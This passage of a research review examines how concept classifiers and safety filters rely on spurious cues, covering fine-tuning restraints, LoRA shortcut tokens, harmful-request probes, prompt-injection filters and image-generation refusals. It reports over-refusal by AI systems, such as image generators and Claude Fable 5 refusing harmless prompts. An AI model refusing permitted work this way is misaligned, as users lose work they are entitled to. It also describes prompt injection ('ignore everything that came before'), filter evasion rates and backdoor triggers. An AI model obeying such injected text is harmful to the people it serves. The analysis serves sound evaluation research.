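Some of the words they confirmed as spurious are also debatable. The SST2 list includes "not", which Joshi and colleagues would call a necessary feature. The toxicity list includes "witches" and "pitches", each one letter away from a common insult. RoBERTa's neighbours for an isolated word depend partly on spelling ("iceberg" is a neighbour of "Spielberg"), so both words may score high because of their spelling rather than because they appear in toxic comments.

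### Keeping the model close to its starting point

The team's remedy is to limit how far fine-tuning can move the model, since the pretrained model has never seen the biased labels. They tried two penalties:

$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\sum_m\left(1-\cos\left(h_m,h_m^{0}\right)\right)\qquad\quad \text{task loss}+\lambda\sum_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0}\right)^2$$

The first compares the model's output h for each token with the pretrained model's output h⁰. The second compares every weight θ with its original value θ⁰. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team also tried freezing the model and training only a new last layer, and freezing it but adding a learned prompt. The Amazon results were:

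| Training method | Spurious score of "movie" | Accuracy on filtered reviews | Accuracy on unfiltered reviews with "book" or "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.4 | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Frozen model, new last layer | 0 | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on token outputs | 2.28 | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalty on weights | 4.83 | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Frozen model, learned prompt | 0 | 94.2% | 92.9% |
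| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 0.09 | 94.8% | 95.6% |

All four restraints help a great deal, and the best comes within three points of training on unfiltered data. For toxic comments, the best was the penalty on weights, which reached 80.9%, compared with 82.2% for unfiltered data.

The movement of spurious words towards genuine ones can't be the whole problem, though Chew and colleagues conclude that it is central. In their own results, when the model is frozen and given a new last layer, no word moves and the spurious score is zero, yet accuracy still falls by 12 points. This happens because the last layer can learn to give weight to "movie" wherever its vector is. A linear probe for a concept works in the same way, so its predictions can depend on a spurious word even when the word's neighbours in the model look normal.

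The claim that "book" and "movie" lose their meaning in fine-tuning may also be too strong. When the team retrained only the last layer of the damaged model on unfiltered reviews, accuracy on the difficult reviews rose to 88.9%, so the model still had most of the information it needed.

A token's nearest neighbours among input embeddings also may not reveal a change that happens later in the model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trained a special token, which started out as the word "thing", to protect language models from a harmful trait during fine-tuning. In two models, the token's input embedding moved far from "thing". In a third, OLMo, it stayed close (cosine similarity 0.77), and the protection came from changes in the model's later activations. Chew and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing last-layer outputs instead of input embeddings, but they still run each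 word on its own.

The penalties also need a suitable strength. The team tried values of λ up to 20,000 and chose 15,000, after finding that stronger penalties greatly improved accuracy on the difficult reviews and reduced it only slightly on the filtered ones. A developer with only biased data could measure the reduction but not the improvement, and would have to assume that the same setting works for a new task.

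### Associations that were there before fine-tuning

All these restraints assume that staying close to the pretrained model is safe. Chew and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude bias in the pretraining data from the scope of their work. In one of their own examples, the nearest neighbours of "black" before any fine-tuning already included "racist", along with "white", "brown" and "silver". A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model would help to preserve the link between "black" and "racist".

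Cai and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion learned from web captions to connect graffiti with illegal activity. If they are right, fine-tuning the generator or CLIP on a carefully balanced dataset with one of these penalties would also preserve that association. Fine-tuning on a biased concept dataset cannot explain the graffiti prototypes either, because Cai and colleagues built them without changing the models' weights.

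A neighbourhood study would need to start from different models to test the caption hypothesis. For example, one small CLIP model could be trained on ordinary captions and another on the same captions without those that mention both graffiti and crime. If "graffiti" were close to "crime" and "illegal" only in the first model, the removed captions would be the likely cause.

### One added token

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W frozen and trains a small correction to it:

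$$W'=W+BA$$

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is called the rank. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries, while a correction of rank 1 has 1,536 trainable numbers and one of rank 64 has 98,304. Freezing the model helped in the Chew study, so such a small correction might offer some protection too.

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding irrelevant tokens, such as dates, country names or bits of web-page code, to training texts of one class. In their clearest example, every training text of the chosen class contained one date. They then added a date to all 25,000 test texts. A model trained without the dates put 14,003 of these texts in class 0 and 10,997 in class 1. A model trained with dates in class 0 put 24,686 in class 0, and one trained with dates in class 1 put 24,488 in class 1.

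This test is more extreme than the filter in the Chew study because the date alone is enough to label every training text correctly. In the Chew study, most reviews contained neither "book" nor "movie", so the model still had to learn from the other words. Many of the experiments with dates also used a different date in each text, so the models associated dates in general with the label. Counting individual tokens could miss this, as it could miss the themes that Zhou and colleagues found in reviews.

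Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis that extends the study, gives a simplified account of why one token can be so powerful. Suppose the added token shifts the vector h of any text by the same amount α in the same direction ψ. A linear classifier with weights w then gives the text a score of

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha\psi)=w\cdot h+\alpha\,(w\cdot\psi)$$

The last term is the same for every text. If a negative review scores −2 and the added term is 5, the total is 3 and the review counts as positive. The shift has a single direction, so a rank-1 correction is enough to learn it, whereas representing a review's meaning probably takes several directions. Mateos Salles doesn't present this as a proof, and real tokens won't shift every text by exactly the same amount.

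### Does the type of fine-tuning matter?

The team measured reliance on the token by comparing accuracy on test sets with and without it. When they added tokens to half of the examples in a class, at 10% of the original token count, their smallest model had an accuracy gap of 20.1 percentage points at rank 1 and 7.0 at rank 64. When they added only a single token, they reported that the gap grew with rank instead.

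The single-token pattern isn't reliable. In one larger model, the gap for country names rose from 0.7 points at rank 1 to 3.0 at rank 64, but the gap for dates fell from 4.2 to 3.6. An earlier version of the paper, also titled *LoRA Users Beware* (Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues, 2025), reported much larger increases with rank, from about 4 points to about 11.

LoRA may not be especially vulnerable either. Full fine-tuning also produced gaps in all five models Mateos Salles tested. For Apple's OpenELM-3B, the gap was 14.8 points with full fine-tuning, 8.6 with LoRA at rank 1 and 1.2 with LoRA at rank 64. This is a rough comparison, because the set-ups may differ in other ways. A mainly theoretical study, *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025), concludes that LoRA is generally more robust than full fine-tuning to backdoors, which are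 hidden triggers planted in training data. It also finds that the rank and the random starting values matter a great deal.

Larger models can also rely on the token. The gap was less than one point for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters but 12.3 points for Mistral Small with 24 billion. Small gaps can understate this reliance, though, because these test sets contain the token only in examples of the class it was tied to, where it can only help the classifier. A model that is right on 95% of the texts without the token can't gain more than five points, however strongly it relies on the token.

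Putting the token in texts of the other class is a more revealing test. Mateos Salles and colleagues did this with a small model trained on texts that another language model had paraphrased to try to remove the added tokens. When most of the tokens survived, adding the opposite class's token changed between 62% and 85% of the predictions.

They also suggest a warning sign based on attention, which determines how much each token contributes to the representations of the others. The entropy of attention is higher when it is more evenly spread, and they recommend investigating a dataset if the entropy for one class is consistently below 95% of the entropy for the other. In their smallest model, attention concentrated on the added dates, and its entropy was 6.9 for a review with dates and 7.6 for one without. But the review without dates is also longer, which tends to raise entropy, so it would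 be better to compare the same review with and without the dates.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences between answers. Stronger spurious correlations often, but not always, made the models worse, and none of the three methods was best on every task.

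### The same test on CLIP

The thesis also includes experiments on CLIP, the model that Cai and colleagues used to build their prototypes. Mateos Salles added coloured patches to pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten equally common classes such as cats and ships, and fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder as a classifier. When every training picture of one class had a patch, accuracy was 10 points lower on test pictures without patches. When five classes had patches, it was 50 points lower. The affected classes make up exactly 10% and 50% of the test pictures, which suggests that the classifier no longer recognised those classes without a patch.

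When only 75% of the pictures in one class had a patch, the gap was at most 0.4 points with LoRA. The other 25% were apparently enough for the classifier to learn what the objects look like. This suggests that a minority of positive examples without the confound can be very valuable in a concept dataset.

A linear probe on the frozen encoder also learned to use the patches. With patches on every picture in all ten classes, its gap was 16.7 points, compared with 77 to 89 for LoRA. But with patches on 75% of the pictures, the probe's gap was 4.4 points, slightly more than the 2.9 to 4.0 points for LoRA. Freezing the encoder therefore clearly helped only when every picture had a patch.

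When Mateos Salles fine-tuned the image and text encoders together to match pictures with captions, as in CLIP's original training, the gap was usually below a tenth of a point. The proposed explanation is that the captions keep the image vectors in place. Each caption names only the class, for example "An image of a cat", so moving an image vector towards the patch's direction could take it further from its caption. This is a hypothesis, and it isn't obvious why the patch couldn't help the model find the right caption just as it helps a classifier find the right class. The experiments cover only one version of CLIP and one dataset.

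Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't apply to graffiti. Every caption in this experiment was correct and none mentioned the patch. If a web caption describes a painted wall as vandalism, matching the picture to its caption would teach the model the association.

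## What confounded classifiers get wrong

A confound may barely affect a classifier's overall accuracy, because the inputs it concerns can be a small share of a test set. Take an invented set of 10,000 images, of which 100 show an offence, 500 show legal murals and 9,400 show other lawful scenes. A classifier catches 90 of the offences and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, including the murals, which gives 198 false alarms. It is right about 97.9% of the images. Its precision, the share of flagged images that do show an offence, is much lower:

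$$\frac{90}{90+198}=31\%$$

Now suppose that the classifier treats painted walls as a sign of crime and flags 60% of the murals instead of 2%. The murals then cause 300 false alarms instead of 10, while the other lawful scenes still cause 188. Accuracy only falls to 95.0%, but precision halves:

$$\frac{90}{90+488}=16\%$$

More than half of the flagged images are now legal murals. Recall, the share of offences that the classifier catches, is 90% in both cases, so measuring recall alone would not reveal the problem.

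Recall can also hide a confound. Suppose 80 of the 100 offences happen in front of a painted wall, and the classifier catches 79 of those but only 11 of the other 20. Its recall is still 90%, but in a city with no painted walls it would catch only 55% of offences. A confounded classifier therefore misses cases of the concept that lack the confound, as well as raising false alarms when the confound appears without the concept. The drop from biased to unbiased reviews in the Chew study includes both kinds of error.

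### Probes for harmful requests

A probe on a language model's activations can detect harmful requests with little compute. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) tested such probes on models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary prompts, using the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt. On new prompts from the same two collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

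The first check was whether the task requires a language model. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, had an accuracy of 84% to 100%, usually above 95%. As with the word counter in *AxBench*, wording alone is enough for most of the separation, so the probes' high accuracy is not evidence that they detect anything deeper.

In the second check, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt but kept the sentence pattern, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", for example. The rewritten prompts were all meant to be harmless, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them correctly. This suggests that the probes were probably responding mainly to the sentence pattern rather than to words like "bomb". When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts to change the pattern as well, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

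Part of this may have other explanations. The rewriting instructions called for replacements that look or sound like the original words, and one example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Rephrasing probably removed some of this odd English along with the sentence pattern. Some rewrites may also have been near-copies of prompts labeled "harmful" in the probe's training data. A useful control would be to rephrase the harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes classified those as harmless too, the recovery would mostly show that they classify GPT-4o's prose as harmless.

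The third check used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts by Paul Röttger and colleagues. Its harmless prompts use alarming words in an innocent sense, as in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts. XSTest is aimed at vocabulary but doesn't completely isolate it, since a question about killing a process has the same form as a question about killing a person. The rewrites, which have the form without the alarming words, triggered false alarms even more often. The two tests use different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that sentence patterns matter at least as much as single words.

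The probes also missed most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained them on ordinary instructions and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench. Probes trained with BeaverTailsEval caught between 11% and 43% of the new harmful prompts. Those trained with ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 15%, and one caught none of HarmBench. The models were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training data. Grammatical form might be part of the reason. If the harmful prompts in training are mostly questions and the ordinary ones are mostly commands, a probe can separate them by form, and it will then miss harmful commands.

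Using a different classifier or layer helped little. Logistic regression and a small neural network also had accuracies of only about 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites of AdvBench. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all missed more than half of AdvBench, and so did probes on models without instruction tuning.

When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The team concludes that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. That is plausible, but the direct questions were about the original collections, where a classifier that only counts words can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites and the XSTest prompts would be a more convincing test.

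### Probes trained on harder examples

If the training data is the problem, a probe trained on prompts where alarming words occur in both classes should do better. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself, where the harmless question about killing a Python process has a harmful counterpart about killing a person. The study covers three Qwen2.5 base models and one Llama 3.1 base model. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type and always tested the probe on a group left out of its training.

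The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest. The best text-only classifier, which counted short character sequences, reached 0.73, and one that counted words reached 0.68. So these probes extract something from the activations that is hard to get from the words alone. The comparison only covers simple text classifiers, though, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

On a second set of prompts, most of the advantage disappeared for some models. This set came largely from OR-Bench, a benchmark with 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign and 655 toxic ones. The probes reached 0.67 to 0.84 there, against 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged these shares of the prompts:

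| Base model | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts that sound harmful | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% |

The last column shows how easy negatives can make a probe look good. With the same toxic prompts, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.94 when the negatives were ordinary instructions, but no more than 0.84 when the negatives were harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos also applied the probes to reasoning models derived from the base models, where the probes flagged even more of these harmless prompts (38% to 68%).

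The labels are less certain here than in XSTest, because they come from OR-Bench's own moderation process. Some of the 1,319 "harmless" prompts may be harmful, in which case flagging them is not an error. But it seems unlikely that a third of the prompts are harmful.

The study also shows that a threshold chosen on one set of prompts may not work on another. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because those generally got lower scores. Wang, Wei and colleagues measured whether the probes' decisions were right, not whether harmful prompts scored higher than harmless ones, so a badly placed threshold could also explain some of the cases missed on HarmBench and AdvBench. That would be easier to fix than a probe that can't tell the prompts apart.

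Together, the two studies suggest that including alarming words in both classes helps, but only with the kinds of innocent use that the training set contains. XSTest has ten types of harmless prompt, with 25 examples of each. OR-Bench uses a different method to create its prompts, and the probes' training set had no examples made that way.

Tsatsos also looked up the vocabulary tokens closest to the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in each model. For Qwen2.5-14B they included "anonymous", "sex", "rape" and "contraception". For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B they were unreadable word fragments. Readable tokens didn't coincide with fewer false alarms. The 32B model had readable tokens such as "dispose", but its probe flagged 29% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, the same share as the Math-7B probe. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the tokens were matched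 to the difference between the class averages, not to the probes' own weights. Still, these results are a reason not to judge a classifier by how sensible its nearest tokens look.

### Trigger words in prompt-injection filters

Prompt injection means inserting text into a language model's input to override its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything that came before. Some developers put a filter in front of the model to catch such text. Because attacks often contain words like "ignore", a filter may learn to flag those words wherever they occur. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether they can ignore a warning in their code, which one leading filter classified as an attack.

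They built a test called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked out the words that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had nothing to do with attacks, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o mini then wrote harmless sentences that each contained one, two or three of these words, and the team checked the sentences by hand. The final test has 339 sentences, 113 for each number of trigger words.

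NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that flags nothing would get a perfect score. The results therefore only make sense next to the filter's false alarms on ordinary prompts and its missed attacks:

| Filter | False alarms on ordinary prompts | False alarms on NotInject | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73% | 99% | 3% |
| Deepset | 66% | 95% | 9% |
| Fmops | 65% | 94% | 7% |
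| ProtectAIv2 | 14% | 43% | 51% |
| LakeraGuard | 9% | 12% | 47% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 5% | 0.3% | 72% |

PromptGuard, from Meta, has the worst score on NotInject, but it also flags nearly three quarters of ordinary prompts, so trigger words aren't its main problem. ProtectAIv2 more clearly relies on trigger words. Its false alarm rate triples when they are present, and it still misses half of the attacks. LlamaGuard3 makes almost no false alarms on NotInject, but it catches only 28% of attacks. It is a general safety model, so it may not classify prompt injection as harmful.

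Very little data may be enough to strengthen the association. Li and Liu trained their own filter on about 76,000 examples, then added 435 attacks in formats that the training data lacked, such as spreadsheets and log files. The filter's detection rate for attacks rose from 70% to 76%, but its false alarm rate on NotInject rose from 25% to 36%. The added data had no harmless examples in matching formats, so it may have tied more words or formats to the "attack" label. Chance may also explain part of the result, since training the same filter twice can give different errors.

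Newer guard models do much better on this test. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the NotInject sentences. Three other models gave more false alarms as the number of trigger words rose. Granite's rate rose the most, from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while the rates for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard stayed below 4%. These are also general safety models, and Li and Liu chose the trigger words for prompt-injection filters, so a model could pass NotInject and still flag harmless sentences that contain words about drugs or weapons.

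### Refusals in image generation

Image generators make the same two kinds of error when they decide which prompts to refuse. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests them with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, wrote most of the harmless prompts by converting questions from an earlier chatbot test, then converted a sample of them into harmful versions. One harmless prompt asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. Two of the systems drew it and two refused.

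The category of illegal activities had some of the highest refusal rates. The last column shows how often a harmful prompt led to an image that a majority of three AI judges considered harmful:

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts that led to a harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 48% | 59% | 31% |
| DALL-E 3 (API) | 43% | 49% | 33% |
| DALL-E 3 (web) | 74% | 67% | 23% |
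| FLUX1.1 Pro | 73% | 58% | 29% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2% | 0% | 78% |

DALL-E 3 on the web and FLUX refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. For example, a prompt for a video game in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes led to a refusal, but a prompt for a secret meeting of smugglers planning such routes in a warehouse did not. The gap for DALL-E 3 could be due to chance, since Cheng and colleagues tested it by hand on only 100 prompts per category. The gap for FLUX is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

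Across all categories, systems that respond safely to a larger share of harmful prompts also tend to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because lowering any filter's threshold makes it flag more prompts of both kinds. But for illegal activities, changing the threshold would not be enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, because four of the five systems refuse both at fairly similar rates. Their filters must be responding mostly to something the two sets have in common, such as the mention of a crime.

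When Gemini rephrased the harmless prompts on illegal activities to make them less alarming, the refusal rate fell from 48% to 2% for Imagen and from 74% to 3% for DALL-E on the web, but only from 73% to 46% for FLUX. This suggests that Imagen and DALL-E respond more to the words of a prompt. FLUX checks the finished picture, so rewording a prompt helps only if it also changes the picture. However, people judged that only 44% of the new prompts kept the original meaning, so the lower refusal rates don't come from wording alone.

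These rates overstate how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal, because the test contains only prompts that look risky and that another model, Chameleon, often refused. All five systems are also at least a generation old. Evidence on current ones is anecdotal, so it shows that the problem still exists but not how common it is. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 classified four harmless design prompts as dangerous cyber content and did so again on several further attempts.

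### Safety classifiers for images

Q16, the detector that graded the images in the Cai study, is itself a concept classifier built on CLIP. *UnsafeBench* (2024) describes how it works. Its developers began with two short prompts, one for positive and one for negative images, and adjusted their embeddings until they matched a set of labelled pictures. Q16 then assigns a new picture to whichever embedding has the higher cosine similarity. If h is the picture's embedding and p₋ and p₊ are the two learned embeddings, it flags the picture when

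$$\frac{h\cdot p_-}{\|h\|\,\|p_-\|}>\frac{h\cdot p_+}{\|h\|\,\|p_+\|}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h\cdot\left(\frac{p_-}{\|p_-\|}-\frac{p_+}{\|p_+\|}\right)>0$$

The length of h cancels, leaving a dot product with a single vector, as in the simplest classifiers described at the start. A morally irrelevant feature, such as paint on a wall, can therefore raise the score if it points in the direction of this vector. Many researchers use Q16 to judge image generators and training datasets, so such errors would affect their results too.

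*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three nudity classifiers on artworks and counted every flag as an error. They flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of the works in a collection of censored art, and between 7.4% and 35.8% of the nudes in a general art collection. The first collection is a harsh test because its works had already run into censorship. The classifier with the fewest errors was more lenient towards nudity in general, not better at distinguishing art from pornography, so it would also let more pornography through.

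These rates can't be applied directly to Q16 and murals. A classifier could in principle learn to distinguish a painted nude from a pornographic photograph, but a picture of a mural rarely shows whether the property owner agreed to it.

Other filters make the opposite error and miss harmful content. Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares each picture's CLIP embedding with embeddings of preset unsafe concepts, most of them sexual. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), people tried to get harmful pictures out of image generators with prompts that look innocent. The safety checker flagged only 40% of the pictures that people judged unsafe. Other image classifiers in the same study caught 99.5% of sexual pictures but only 59% of violent ones and 30% of hateful ones, although the last figure comes from a dozen examples. Classifiers that read only the prompt caught 21% of the sexual cases and 39%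 of the violent ones. Such low rates would be expected if these classifiers depend on alarming words, which the prompts were written to avoid. Cheng and colleagues mention a prompt for a baby asleep in a puddle of red paint, which looks harmless as text but may produce a picture that suggests blood.

Unfamiliar cultural content can escape filters for a similar reason. On all five image generators tested in *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), filters missed harmful prompts that depend on knowledge of a particular culture more often than harmful prompts with more familiar warning signs. A filter trained mainly on Western examples could therefore flag harmless street art and also miss a hateful symbol that was absent from its training data.

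Combining several filters doesn't solve the problem if they share a confound. The image dataset *MONET* (2026) excludes every picture that any one of three detectors flagged, a rule chosen to reduce missed cases even though it adds false alarms. If each of three detectors misses 10% of harmful pictures and their errors are independent, only 0.1% get past all three, while a false-alarm rate of 2% each adds up to about 6%. But if all three depend on the same visible cue, they miss the same pictures, and using all three catches few that one alone would miss.

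### Does erasing "illegal activity" remove legal murals?

In Cai and colleagues' system, a request for a mural on a community centre could well match prototype 5, which is about large murals. The user would then receive an altered picture instead of a refusal, and might not know why.

How much the picture would change depends on the strengths of the two steering terms. In the simplest case, the prompt and the prototype change the model's noise prediction by the same amount Δ. The request then adds αΔ and the prototype subtracts βΔ, which leaves

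$$(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta$$

Cai and colleagues used α = 7.5 for most experiments. With β = 5, the request for a mural would have a third of its usual strength, and with β = 7.5 it would have none. A real request and prototype won't match this exactly, so other parts of the picture, such as the building or the people in front of it, should be affected less than the paint.

The study didn't test legal murals. When the team erased Snoopy and the style of Van Gogh together, they checked that the generator could still draw an ordinary dog. For "illegal activity" and the other broad concepts, they relied on general measures, such as how closely the pictures match their prompts and how much a sample of 1,000 pictures differs statistically from the original model's. If only a few of those pictures contain murals, losing every mural would hardly change the result, for the same reason that accuracy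 barely changed in the example of 10,000 images.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticises erasure research in general for usually testing on everyday scenes from a standard photo collection. Few of these scenes are closely related to the erased concept, so the tests miss damage to its neighbours. Studies that test neighbouring concepts regularly find such damage. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), erasing "koala" made the generator worse at drawing tree kangaroos. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, affected closely related concepts but few others. Oddly, it also affected two unrelated concepts, the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure for church bells). *SELECT* (2025) also found that side effects are concentrated in concepts close to the erased one.

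The damage from erasing a concept seems to spread further for artistic styles than for objects. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) compared the effects on near, middling and distant concepts, and found that a smaller share of the damage fell on near concepts when the target was an artist's style than when it was an object. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) shows that some methods for erasing Van Gogh also change pictures of churches and pictures in the style of Picasso. Graffiti is partly an object, the painted wall, and partly a style, so a graffiti prototype could affect illustrations or posters with similar lettering as well as murals.

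Legal murals are therefore probably among the pictures most at risk. However, some of these studies tested methods that edit the generator itself, which can affect any prompt. The prototype system steers only prompts close to a prototype, so it should do less damage elsewhere. To measure the damage to murals, one could take a few hundred prompts for commissioned murals and generate pictures with and without the prototypes, using the same seeds. People would then judge whether each picture still shows the mural. The system should also record which prototype it chose each time. Prompts for framed paintings would show whether the effect extends to art in general.

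Erasure can also fail to remove the concept it targets. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that generators still drew objects like couches and teddy bears after an attempt to erase these concepts and their variants. Cai and colleagues report that prompts designed to get around erasure succeeded 7% to 15% of the time against the prototype system, compared with 64% to 91% without protection. None of that system's prototypes for "illegal activity" concerns fraud, so a prompt for a picture of someone forging a passport may not be close enough to any of them to trigger the steering.

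## Finding confounds in a concept classifier

The tests of harmful-request probes and injection filters worked because researchers already suspected a cause and wrote inputs to expose it. A developer with a new concept classifier often has no such suspicion, so the search has two stages. The first stage lists candidate confounds, which are words, themes or visual features that the classifier might use in place of the concept. The easiest sources of candidates are the z-test on the training data, the top associated tokens that beat the chance baseline and, for a fine-tuned model, the spurious score. The second stage changes each candidate in the inputs and measures the effect on the classifier's output, because only a change in the output shows that the classifier uses the candidate.

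### Ranking influential words across datasets

Wang and colleagues separate spurious from genuine tokens with a trained text classifier and two datasets for the same task, such as film and restaurant reviews labelled by sentiment. Their method produces a ranked list of words that may be spurious.

They begin by measuring how much each word influences the classifier. For every text, they take the attention that each word receives when BERT's last layer forms the vector used for classification, and multiply it by the probability of the predicted label. Texts classified as negative count with a minus sign. They then average over the dataset and apply a penalty to rare words, which can get a high average by luck:

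$$\text{importance}_t=\log I_t-\frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

I_t is the word's normalised average, c_t is the number of times it occurs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 4, the penalty is 5.8 for a word that occurs once and 0.9 for a word that occurs 100 times. Only 28 of the top fifty words for λ = 4 are also in the top fifty for λ = 10.

The next step is to rescale the scores in each dataset to between 0 and 1 and subtract one dataset's scores from the other's. Suppose "Spielberg" scores .9 in film reviews and .2 in restaurant reviews, while "great" scores .95 and .90. The differences are .70 and .05, so this step flags "Spielberg" as possibly spurious but not "great". It would also flag "delicious" in the restaurant reviews because the word is rare in film reviews, even though it is a genuine sign of praise.

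To avoid wrongly flagging words like "delicious", Wang and colleagues replace each suspected word with words of similar meaning and drop it from the list of possible spurious words if accuracy hardly changes. "Bread" stayed on the list for kitchen products. In one review, replacing it with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Three people judged whether each of the top fifty words determines the sentiment of its sentences. The share they judged spurious rose with each step:

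| Dataset | Influence alone | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen product reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The kitchen list was easy because it is mostly products and brands, such as "utensils" and "Pyrex". A test with known answers is more informative. Wang and colleagues applied their method to a classifier that distinguishes surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Nine tenths of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons had been removed from the training data, so gender predicted the job. The method's top fifty words included nine of the twelve gendered words that the classifier should have ignored.

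Comparing datasets can't reveal a confound that both of them share. If a language model wrote two collections about illegal activity and mentioned murals in both, "mural" would score high in each and be removed from the list. The replacement step can also miss a spurious word. A classifier that associates painted walls in general with crime will give the same output for "mural" and "street art", which makes "mural" look genuinely related to crime. The step can also wrongly flag a genuine word, because some of the replacements aren't synonyms, such as "ipod" for "iPhone".

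### Comparing trained weights with words

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues present a method called BEE. It needs the training data and a model, such as CLIP, that can embed both the examples and short phrases in one space. It doesn't need a second dataset.

BEE trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. The weights for each class start out as the embedding of the class name, so those for "fire truck" begin as CLIP's vector for these words. Training then moves the weights towards whatever separates the classes in the data. To find candidate phrases, Păduraru and colleagues caption the training pictures automatically and extract key phrases from the captions. A language model and a dictionary then remove phrases that refer to any of the classes. Each remaining phrase c gets a score for each class k:

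$$s_{k,c}=w_k\cdot e_c-\min_{k'}\left(w_{k'}\cdot e_c\right)$$

Here w_k is the trained weight vector of the class and e_c is the embedding of the phrase. The subtraction lowers the score of phrases that are close to every class. Suppose a classifier has the classes "illegal" and "lawful", and "mural" has a dot product of .30 with the first and .12 with the second. Then "mural" scores .18 for "illegal". A phrase with dot products of .22 and .20 scores only .02, although it is also fairly close to "illegal".

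To decide how many phrases to keep, BEE sorts the scores, smooths them and draws a straight line from the highest to the lowest. The cut-off is where the curve is furthest below the line. For the scores .30, .28, .10, .08 and .06, without smoothing, the cut-off is at the third score, where the curve is at .10 and the line is at .18. The cut-off depends only on the shape of the curve, so it doesn't show whether the scores are higher than chance would produce.

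For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one suspect for "fire truck" was "firemen". Păduraru and colleagues tested this and two other suspects by generating 1,000 pictures for each prompt and checking them by hand. In each case the suspect appears next to an animal from a different class:

| Animal in the picture | Suspect added | Animal recognised, before and after | Absent class predicted after |
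|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% → 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% → 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% → 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

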